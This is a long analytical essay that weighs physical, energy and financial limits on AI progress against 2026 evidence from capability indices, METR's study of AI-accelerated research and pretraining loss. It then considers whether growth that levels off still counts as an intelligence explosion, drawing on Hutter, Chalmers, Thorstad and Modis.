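The density of chips, meaning the number of transistors in a given area, now seems to be rising more slowly than Moore's law would suggest. IBM's 2026 chip technology is nearly twice as dense as its 2021 version, whereas a doubling every two years would have made it more than five times as dense. (Two prototypes from one company are thin evidence of a trend.)

*Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* cites a warning in the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast, that logic circuits are nearing fundamental limits because transistors have a minimum useful size. Better manufacturing tools would not change that size. Leading factories also cost up to $20 billion each, and each new generation costs more than the last.

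Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that GPUs, the chips that train most AI systems, will stop improving between 2027 and 2035 if transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometres. Their performance would then peak at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in single precision (32-bit numbers). The forecast comes from a model based on transistor size and the number of cores, which together explain almost all past progress in GPU performance. It assumes that no new technology replaces current transistors.

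A Rubin chip already does about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. The forecast concerns a different number format, so this doesn't refute it, but it shows how engineers can exceed a limit by changing the work the chip does. Chips can also become cheaper after they stop improving, as manufacturers gain experience and pay off their factories.

Moore's law can explain only a small part of the growth in computation used to train AI. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the computation used to train leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. That is about 30 doublings in 14 years, of which Moore's law could account for seven. Most of the rest came from buying more chips, running them for longer and designing them specifically for AI.

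The argument from Moore's law therefore rests on one technology, the silicon transistor, whose improvement is limited by the size of atoms and the price of factories. The argument gives good reason to expect chips to improve more slowly around 2030, but much weaker reason to expect the same of AI.

### Dettmers's argument and Fu's reply

The AI researcher Tim Dettmers makes a broader version of this argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), where he objects to treating hardware improvements and superintelligence as purely abstract ideas. In a passage reposted in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), he blames this habit on Oxford-style philosophy and Bay Area rationalism, and says instead that "computation is physical".

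A chip has to move numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and moving them takes time and energy. Dettmers argues that GPUs' performance per dollar peaked around 2018. He attributes later gains to features that engineers can add only once, such as shorter number formats, and argues that each further step in AI capability takes exponentially more resources. An older forum comment under the name tim_dettmers argues that silicon packed as densely as brain tissue would overheat, and that even with perfect cooling nobody would know how to manufacture it.

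Recent chips partly support this. An H100 from 2023 does 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, and a whole Rubin site does 1.6 × 10¹², including the energy used by cooling and other equipment. If such equipment would also double the H100's power use, the gain is a factor of 2.3 in about three years. With each chip using its shortest format, 8 bits for the H100 and 4 for Rubin, the gain is about tenfold. So two of the roughly 3.3 doublings in efficiency came from shorter numbers, and a 4-bit format can't be halved many more times.

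Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, published a reply within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that developers vastly underuse the chips they have and that designing software and hardware together will provide the next tenfold gain. Plushcap's *Research POV*, another summary, adds that leading training runs often achieve only about 20% utilisation.

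Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain. Training computation has recently grown 4.2-fold a year, so this would equal about 13 months of growth. It would also be a one-time gain of the kind Dettmers describes. Fu's reply is a good reason not to expect hardware to hold AI back immediately, but it doesn't settle what happens once developers are fully using their hardware.

AI can also advance without better hardware. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training recipes cut it by a further factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of 44, or 1.9 per year. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a hundred-millionth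 of the estimate for GPT-6, so the rate for the largest models could be quite different.

Worries like Dettmers's are not new. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) pointed out that the computers of the day had limited even Frank Rosenblatt's first neural networks, and that it would not be unusual for this to happen again. It also found that deep learning's use of computation was growing faster than the known theoretical minimum, which suggested room for large savings.

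Dettmers's argument, like the one from Moore's law, is mostly about a particular technology. Physical laws explain why moving data takes energy, but they don't imply that the GPU is the last good design. The exponential cost of further progress is a budget limit rather than a physical one.

### The energy needs of a superintelligence

Another argument is that a superintelligence would need more energy than anyone could supply. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, note that present chips are orders of magnitude less efficient than brains. They argue that a superintelligence would also have to surpass a large population of people, not just one, which multiplies the energy needed. They estimate the total with their "Erasi equation" (Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence).

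Stiefel and Coggan called this a hard limit in their preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*. In the published paper, they conclude more cautiously that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future "based on current computer architectures", and they name imitation of biology and other new technologies as possible solutions. Their argument is therefore about a technology and could hardly be about a law of physics, because the brain achieves human intelligence on 20 watts.

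Krauss's estimate that one mind would need more than 10 terawatts has the same weakness, because it assumed the efficiency of computers at the time. The next table instead uses the efficiency of a Rubin site at 8 bits. It compares the power use of a million human-level minds, as an example of a large population, with the world's average electricity supply of about 3.5 terawatts.

| Assumed speed of a brain, operations per second | Power for one mind | Power for a million minds | Share of world electricity |
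|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 140 watts | 140 megawatts | 0.004% |
| 10¹⁸ | 140 kilowatts | 140 gigawatts | 4% |
| 4 × 10²⁰ (implied by Krauss) | 57 megawatts | 57 terawatts | 16 times the supply |

At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one mind would cost about a cent an hour in the first row, $10 in the second and $4,000 in the third. All of this assumes that chips run at peak speed and that AI software gets as much out of each operation as a brain does.

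The energy argument holds under the highest estimate but not under the lowest. Under the estimates in between, running a million minds would noticeably strain electricity grids but would still be possible. Until someone narrows the range, energy estimates can't support a confident forecast either way.

### Chips, electricity and money in 2026

The strongest case for an early slowdown is financial. *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from the technology and security research centre CSET, extrapolated the cost of the largest training runs. It found that the trend would become unsustainable before the end of the decade, even if the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years instead of every four.

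If training computation keeps doubling every five and a half months, as it has more recently, and computing per dollar doubles every four years, the largest training run will cost about 800 times as much in five years. Even if computing per dollar doubled every two years, the largest run would cost about 340 times as much, so cheaper chips can't sustain this growth for long.

Buyers have kept paying for AI chips so far. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the chipmaker's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, about twice the figure a year earlier. Data centres supplied around 93% of it, or about $430 billion a year at that rate. Net income was $65.3 billion, more than half of revenue, so competition could make chips much cheaper without any technical progress.

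The doubling can't last, though. After five more years at that pace, data-centre sales would reach nearly $14 trillion a year, more than a tenth of the world's present economic output of about $120 trillion. After eight, they would almost equal that output. Spending on AI chips can therefore grow by perhaps one order of magnitude, or two at the very most, whereas chip efficiency can improve by more than six before it reaches Landauer's bound.

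AI progress would slow considerably but not stop. If the number of chips and the length of training runs stopped growing, computation would increase only through better chips, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. With algorithms still improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year instead of tenfold, which still means doubling every six months. But algorithms might also improve more slowly if researchers need ever more computing power for their experiments.

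Electricity could become scarce on a similar timescale. AI chips used at most about 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025. If their consumption tripled every year, by early 2029 they would use about a quarter of the early 2025 world supply. Sunlight could provide far more, but companies would have to build the power stations and transmission lines first.

AI companies also need sites for their data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports on US local votes held on 3 November, citing CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) reports that opponents object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. Such votes can delay construction, but a developer who loses one can often build in another town, state or country, so only much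 wider opposition would slow AI as a whole.

Debt is a more general weak point. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. That is about 70% of Nvidia's annualised data-centre sales, although far from all of the borrowed money is spent on chips. The Bank of England warned that AI financing was becoming more complex and circular, which makes financial problems more likely to spread. If lenders lost confidence, construction could slow within months. The cause would be financial rather than physical, and growth could resume when lending did.

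### The record of progress

If any limits were already slowing AI, measures of its ability should show it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. The table extends a trend of 14 points a year from the first reasoning model's score.

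| Model | Date | Score | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 149 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 161 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167 |

The last score, from Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), is seven points above the line, equal to six months of progress at the earlier rate. One model does not establish a new trend, and the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 alone spans more than six points. Still, these scores show no clear sign of a slowdown.

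Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on the fourth, which is based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Models get only five attempts at those tasks and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. Progress may be fastest on the kinds of work developers train models for.

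METR looked for acceleration inside a single company. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

- Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
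- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4.
- METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was also confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

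A rival interpretation doesn't require AI to have sped up research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning training arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If each company sped up once, Anthropic may have benefited from the same technique a year later. This fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fairly well. If so, the acceleration might not continue, but that wouldn't mean progress was slowing.

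At the other extreme, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But a single doubling of speed is equally consistent with a permanent, constant gain. According to METR's *Notes*, Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. If that has only doubled the pace of progress, other parts of the work, such as experiments, are already limiting the gain.

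The most striking evidence is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure using the sentence "I really like chocolate". A model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over a long text. Up to early 2026, the loss fell by 0.022 a year, which corresponds to raising the typical probability of the correct next word, or part of a word, by about 2% a year. It later fell at a rate of 0.156 a year, which corresponds to an increase of 17% a year.

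OpenAI's loss fell seven times faster, although, as Cotra and Denain note, standard scaling laws predict that the decline should slow when computation grows at a steady exponential rate. Under these laws, loss consists of a fixed minimum plus a reducible part that shrinks by a constant percentage each time computation grows tenfold. If that percentage is 11, for example, a reducible loss of 1.00 falls to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.71, with each drop smaller than the last.

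Several things other than an explosion in progress could explain this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. A change in how models split text into pieces could also distort comparisons between old and new models. The test text is OpenAI's own code, so training on more code might improve the score without making the model better at everything else.

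The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) gives a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it fixed the problem, two years of research paid off at once. The fall between early 2024 and November 2026 averages about 0.06 a year, so a steady underlying pace could look like a sudden acceleration. If so, the jump is a poor guide to the pace in 2027, but it is still evidence against the view that pretraining had run out of room.

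Loss also leaves out a large part of AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and stressed that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capabilities index. That gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

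Together, these results make it very unlikely that any limit was slowing AI overall by late 2026. They are weak evidence about 2028, because companies were still increasing their spending each year, and a budget limit would not show up until those increases stopped. They also don't measure progress on tasks that are hard to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

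### Inferring a ceiling from part of a curve

Fitting an S-curve to past progress is a poor way to estimate the ceiling when growth has covered only a small part of the curve. Forecasters sometimes use this method to avoid arguments about causes. The table compares two logistic curves that start at 1 and initially double about once a year, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of a million.

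| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 3.88 | 4.7 | 24 | 91 | 100 |
| Ceiling of 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.9 | 32 | 1,023 | 512,000 |

By the time the upper curve in the table reaches 5, the two curves differ by about 4%. They are even harder to tell apart in practice, because a forecaster doesn't know the doubling time in advance. If the curve with the higher ceiling doubles every 12.3 months instead of every 12, the two stay within 1% of each other up to 5. Nobody measures AI progress that precisely. METR's interval for the speed-up at Anthropic runs from 1.5 to 2.8, nearly a factor of two.

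In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) generated points from known S-curves, added random errors, fitted new curves and compared them with the originals. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover about half of the curve and each point has an error of 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one nine times out of ten.

That is quite accurate, but the rule helps only people who know they are halfway up. Data that stop at a level of 5 cover 5% of the range up to a ceiling of 100, but 0.0005% of the range up to a ceiling of a million. The simulations also assume that growth is logistic. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling when its yearly gains are largest, whereas a Gompertz curve is at only 37%. If gains peak at a level of 100, the ceiling is 200 if the curve is logistic and 272 if it is Gompertz.

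A 2026 dispute over real data shows the difficulty. METR had found that the time horizon of leading models, its measure of how long a task they can complete, doubled every seven months from 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models. On that curve, the point of fastest growth had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their curve typically missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes, and METR's exponential by about 18.

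The comparison favours the S-curve more than it should. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, so the latest models, which have the longest horizons, dominated the fit. METR minimised errors on a logarithmic scale, where a 10% error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, but say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast. They succeed in that narrower aim.

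Their curve can still be checked against a newer model. METR's estimates at the time were about an hour and a half for o3, from April 2025, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, from August. A logistic curve that was halfway up in June must therefore level off somewhere between about 3 and 4.6 hours. The newest model in the fit dates from 19 November 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days later, and METR put its horizon at 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure quoted in AXRP's episode *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein. The model was above the ceiling before the paper appeared. (METR's interval for it was very wide, from under two hours to more than twenty, so this is strong evidence only in combination with later progress.)

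Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the reasoning added to it. The base curve grows fastest in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. They prove that a series of such curves, each starting as the previous one flattens, can look like continuous rapid growth until the final one flattens. Continued progress then depends on researchers finding another technique as important as reasoning, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that no one can predict from a curve whether that will happen.

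This two-part model's forecast diverges from METR's exponential in July 2026 and then plateaus. The evidence since then has gone against it. The best score on the capabilities index rose from 162 in June to 174 in November, and OpenAI's base models improved faster after early 2026. This isn't a direct test, because the forecast is about time horizons, but an approaching plateau should have had some visible effect on these other measures.

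METR's own later estimates had already moved in the other direction. *METR Time Horizons* reports that an update put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, or tenfold growth a year. Critics suspected that some of this progress came from companies spending unsustainable amounts on running each model. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view and suggests checking whether the cost of completing the tasks grows faster than their length.

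AI progress can appear to slow because scores on a test are approaching 100%. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) bases its case for diminishing returns on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The best score rose by 16.1 points in 2021 but only 3.6 in 2025, while annual research spending grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. However, raising a score from 44% to 60% eliminates 29% of the wrong answers, while raising it from 88.7% to 92.3% eliminates 32%, so the second improvement is slightly larger by that measure.

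A real plateau can also be temporary. Transformer recounts that reports in late 2024 declared scaling dead, and that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when it came out the following February. OpenAI's data later confirmed part of this story. According to Mowshowitz, pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. An S-curve fitted to those models at the end of 2025 would have put the ceiling just ahead. A few months later, the loss was falling faster than at any earlier time in the record.

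## Whether growth towards a distant ceiling is still an explosion

A rise in machine intelligence that levels off can still be an explosion, because none of the main definitions of the term requires intelligence to become infinite. Some definitions depend on how fast machines improve, some on how far they surpass people, and some on whether growth keeps accelerating, so the same forecast can meet one definition but not another.

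### What different authors require

Hutter defines an intelligence explosion as "rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond human level" and puts no figure on "rapidly" or "far".

For Chalmers, a superintelligence is as far above us as we are above a mouse, which could mean, for example, 100 times human intelligence. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, reaching that level would take 49 generations. Chalmers stipulates that superintelligence should follow within decades of the first machine that surpasses every human, and he thinks "within years" would be reasonable too. If each generation took three months, 49 would take about 12 years.

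As Thorstad states it, the singularity hypothesis also requires growth to keep accelerating while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. Growth can accelerate in absolute or relative terms. If a quantity goes from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4, its relative growth is steady at 100% per step, but the second increase is twice as large in absolute terms. Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms, while hyperbolic growth accelerates in both. Thorstad accepts either as a version of the hypothesis, provided that it is fast enough.

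*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* counts how many years of AI progress fit into a single year. This measures only the pace of progress and doesn't require AI to reach any minimum level.

| Source | How fast | How high | Must growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter | Rapidly | Far beyond the human level | No |
| Chalmers | Within decades or years | As far above us as we are above a mouse | No |
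| Thorstad | Fast enough to cause a break in history | Several orders of magnitude above the average human | Yes, at least in absolute terms |
| Davidson and Houlden | Several years of progress in one | No minimum | No |

The table contains three separate criteria: speed, height and a rising growth rate. In the examples below, a process meets the first if it takes ten years or less, the second if the quantity grows at least a hundredfold, and the third if the percentage growth rate increases along the way. These thresholds are arbitrary, but most of the examples are far from them.

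Logistic curves can differ greatly in speed and height. A logistic curve takes about 13 of its early doubling times to go from 1% to 99% of its ceiling, which is 13 days if it starts by doubling daily and 1,300 years if it starts by doubling once a century. At either speed, the ceiling can be 5% above the human level or a billion times above it. A pure logistic curve fails the third criterion because its percentage growth rate always falls, but in some other S-shaped curves that rate rises for a long time before the curve levels off.

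### Five test cases

In a fission bomb, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. Ord takes the term "generation time" partly from this process, where it means the average time from one fission to the next, roughly ten billionths of a second in a bomb. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, of which a little under one kilogram split, or about 2 × 10²⁴ atoms. If every fission sets off two more, splitting that many atoms takes 81 doublings, which last less than a millionth of a second in total.

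The number of uranium atoms puts a firm ceiling on this growth, and that ceiling is known in advance. The reaction stopped about six doublings short of splitting all the uranium because the heat blew the core apart, but everyone still calls it an explosion. Its growth rate didn't rise, since the doubling time stayed about the same until the core expanded and the reaction died out. A definition of an explosion that requires a rising percentage growth rate would therefore exclude atomic bombs.

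A large power reactor takes about six hours to split the same amount of uranium and releases the same total energy, so the bomb is an explosion only because it releases that energy much faster.

Thorstad's example of slow exponential growth, at 2% a year, has no ceiling, but it takes almost 350 years to produce a thousandfold rise.

**A low ceiling reached in a week.** Suppose AI goes from the level of the best human to 5% above it within a week and then stops improving for good. The change is fast, but it ends far below any of the heights in the table above. The case is less clear if the AI also thinks quickly. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, but he thinks a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have at least some of the effects of an explosion. A mind slightly better than the best human and a thousand times as fast would do nearly three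 years of thinking in a day.

A millionfold rise over 300 years would end high enough to satisfy Chalmers and Thorstad, but it amounts to one doubling every 15 years, or 4.7% a year. According to figures from the economist Robin Hanson that Hutter quotes, the world economy already doubles about that often.

If AI makes progress ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, how dramatic the result is depends on the original pace. Growth of 2% a year would become 22% a year, and a thousandfold rise would still take 35 years. But effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so a tenfold speed-up would add ten orders of magnitude in a year and use up the estimated headroom on Earth in a little over two years.

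| Case | Fast? | High? | Rising percentage growth rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear detonation | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2% a year | No | Yes, eventually | No |
| Low ceiling reached in a week | Yes | No | Perhaps briefly |
| Millionfold rise over 300 years | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Effective compute growing ten times faster | Yes | Yes, if it lasts a few months | Only when the speed-up begins |

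The most sensible definition of an explosion combines how fast something grows with how high it gets. The detonation meets both criteria, while the slow cases fail on speed and the low one fails on height. A rising growth rate is better understood as one way to become fast than as a requirement, since a process that is already fast doesn't need it.

Ord does not use the word "explosion" for a constant speed-up, but he warns that a speed-up of this kind could bring many of the same dangers. For example, a company a few months ahead of its rivals would have a much larger lead in capability, and society would have less time to learn from each generation of AI before the next one arrived.

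Hutter calls some of the lesser outcomes a "phase transition", with Hanson's history of growth in mind. By Hanson's estimates, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson suggests that superhuman machines could bring the doubling time down to a month or even a week. At one doubling a month, the economy would grow a thousandfold in ten months. That is an explosion by the criteria of speed and height, even if Hutter calls it a phase transition.

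### The population explosion

World population is the best-documented case of growth that seemed to be heading for infinity and then levelled off. In most species, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. But people can communicate and cooperate, so von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that a larger population would overcome natural hazards better and therefore grow faster. This resembles the feedback in Good's argument, with people in place of machines.

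The resulting formula is

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the date in years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, calls the model surprisingly accurate.

| Year | 1900 | 1960 | 1975 | 1994 | 2010 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, billions | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 10.9 | 27 | 96 |
| Actual, billions | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 8.2 |

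For more than thirty years, the world's population was larger than the forecast had predicted. Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms points out that this was still true in 1994, halfway between the forecast and the date when it predicted the population would become infinite.

By then, however, the growth rate had been too low for about two decades. It peaked at slightly over 2% a year in the late 1960s, when the formula gave 1.7%. The two rates crossed in the mid-1970s, and by 1994 the formula gave 3% while the actual rate was about 1.5%. Population stayed ahead of schedule only because of its earlier lead. A level can therefore match a hyperbolic forecast long after growth has fallen below the forecast rate, so there is good reason to check growth rates as well as levels in AI.

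Population growth slowed because families became smaller, rather than because food ran short. *End of the world in 2026?*, a post with an interactive version of the model, attributes the model's failure to the missing assumption of finite resources, and a sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, gets a reasonable fit by adding a logistic limit. But a good fit doesn't identify the cause. Von Foerster had described how smaller families could slow growth, though the formula left this out. He calculated that a stable population would require an average family of just over two children, and expected that society would need some control mechanism to get there. The world average has since fallen to a little over two, mostly without such a mechanism.

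Thorstad thinks the surge will turn out to have had only "a relatively modest effect on total population". The obvious reply is that the number of people has risen from roughly one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion, and that this changed nearly everything about how people live. Few people find the ordinary phrase "population explosion" misleading.

Both sides can accept every figure in the table, so this disagreement is about what "explosion" means. By the criteria above, population had a rising growth rate for centuries, but its growth was neither fast nor high. It will have grown about tenfold in the almost three centuries between 1800 and its expected peak in the 2080s. Thorstad is right that the same rise in machine intelligence would fall well short of the singularity hypothesis.

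The comparison also supports a stronger sceptical point, which doesn't depend on how "explosion" is defined. In 1960 a hyperbola fitted population estimates going back almost two thousand years, yet population will grow only about 3.4-fold between then and its peak, which is less than two doublings. The long record of accelerating growth therefore did not guarantee even two more doublings.

### Modis's case for an S-curve

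The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, extends this kind of reasoning to technology as a whole. His chapter, published in 2012, argues against the singularity that Kurzweil predicted and gives three reasons:

1. All natural growth that looks exponential eventually turns out to follow an S-curve.
2. Important trends were already slowing, including American economic output, Moore's law and the number of internet users.
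3. Society brings runaway trends under control, as it did with deadly car accidents, AIDS and overpopulation.

Even if the first reason always holds, it rules out only endless growth. To rule out an explosion, Modis must also show that the S-curve will level off soon. He equates Kurzweil's "knee", the point where exponential growth becomes dramatic, with the point where an S-curve starts to fall below the matching exponential. From this he infers that growth has only about one more order of magnitude to go.

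That figure comes from the geometry of the logistic curve and would be the same for any ceiling. A logistic curve is 10% below the matching exponential when it has reached 10% of its ceiling, so it can still grow tenfold. If we counted the departure from 1% below the exponential instead, it could still grow a hundredfold. The calculation is useful to someone who can already see the curve bending, but it can't establish that the bend has begun. Kurzweil's knee can't establish this either, because an exponential curve has no special point, and where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the graph.

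In his reply, printed with the chapter, Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. He claims that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so the computing power a dollar buys keeps rising. Modis answers in the chapter that a series of small S-curves lies within a larger one that must also level off. Kurzweil doesn't deny this, but estimates from the physics of computation that a trillionfold improvement is still possible. Both men agree that there is a ceiling, but disagree about whether one order of magnitude of improvement remains or about twelve.

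In support of the second reason, Modis wrote that the number of internet users had stopped growing for the time being, but it has since more than doubled. His argument from Moore's law was stronger. Based on the S-curve, he also expected the overall rate of change to start falling soon, so that the baby boomers would have seen more change than anyone before or after them. Measures of AI progress up to late 2026 suggest the opposite, although they cover only one technology.

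The third reason deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it doesn't require a ceiling and it fits what happened to population. Chalmers and Hutter both think the most likely obstacle to an explosion is that people, or the machines, may not want to continue. A deliberate slowdown could come at any level of intelligence. How likely it is depends on politics and competition, and growth curves contain very little information about either.

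In his reply to Modis, Vinge asks what level of computation and software is enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will get that far. If it does, it hardly matters for his purposes that growth levels off later.

### Whether a short burst is enough

One objection to Thorstad's requirement of sustained growth is that a few days of explosive growth might be enough. Thorstad replies in a forum comment that accelerating growth that doesn't last gives something like world population from 1800 to 2000, which is "impressive but hardly a discontinuity" of the sort that the word "singularity" suggests.

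The example shows that "sustained" must refer to the number of doublings, not the length of time. Population growth went on for two centuries, far longer than any scenario for an intelligence explosion, but covered less than one order of magnitude. Thorstad's paper likewise requires high growth rates to continue "as intelligence grows by many orders of magnitude".

If so, a short burst can meet the requirement. A commenter on *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a post that argues from Landauer's bound, imagines AI that improves itself for one week and stops after ten doublings beyond the human level. It then beats people in every field as thoroughly as the best chess programs beat them at chess, and it costs a dollar an hour. The commenter would call this "definitely the singularity". Thorstad should agree, since ten doublings are a factor of 1,024, at the top of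 the two to three orders of magnitude that he reports as a minimum target. But the doublings would have to average less than 17 hours each, which is hard to believe given the limits on pace.

Thorstad mentions that the argument could avoid the need for sustained growth by supposing that AI reaches superintelligence in one or a few sudden leaps. He considers this harder to defend, and notes that it abandons the usual argument that machines improve themselves step by step. His objection seems fair, because a single leap might happen but Good's argument would give no reason to expect it.

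Evidence for sustained growth also has to cover the range over which the growth is claimed. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also shifts from intelligence to design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but still unable to design a computer. Both objections are sound. The example makes it plausible that small differences in ability can have large effects, but it is not evidence that they will continue to do so for ten doublings beyond the human level.

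### Why headroom is not enough

The post about Landauer's bound also assumes that intelligence rises less than proportionally with computation and that algorithms cannot improve forever. From the bound and these assumptions, it concludes that growth would probably break down before a singularity. A commenter points out that the premises support only a breakdown at some point, not necessarily before a singularity. The physical part of the argument is also weaker than it looks. The post puts the energy cost of computing at about one euro per 10²² FLOP, but at Landauer's bound that many 8-bit operations would need only about 330 joules, which cost less than a thousandth of a cent.

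Another commenter suggests that intelligence may follow a logistic curve with people near the bottom, and that the difference between a machine a million times smarter and one a billion times smarter might not matter to an ordinary person. The sceptic answers that nobody knows whether anything much more intelligent than people can exist. If human IQs range from 50 to 200, the scale might continue a thousand times further or stop at 210.

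A human brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours of energy in its first twenty years, so physics clearly allows human-level intelligence with little energy. That figure leaves out the evolution that produced much of the brain's design, but a machine could also start from a finished design. No comparable example exists for intelligence far above the human level, so the case for it has to rest on how unlikely it is that evolution stopped just short of the maximum.

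Headroom is necessary for an intelligence explosion, but even ample headroom doesn't mean one will happen. Thorstad writes that it is not enough to show that sustained rapid growth is physically possible or that the evidence fails to rule it out.

If an explosion can happen only with ample headroom, then someone who learns that the headroom exists should divide their earlier probability of an explosion by the probability they had given to ample headroom.

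| Earlier probability of an explosion | Earlier probability of ample headroom | New probability of an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% |

People who doubted an explosion mainly because of Landauer's bound have therefore lost that reason and should now think one much more likely. People who never took the physical objection seriously should hardly change their view.

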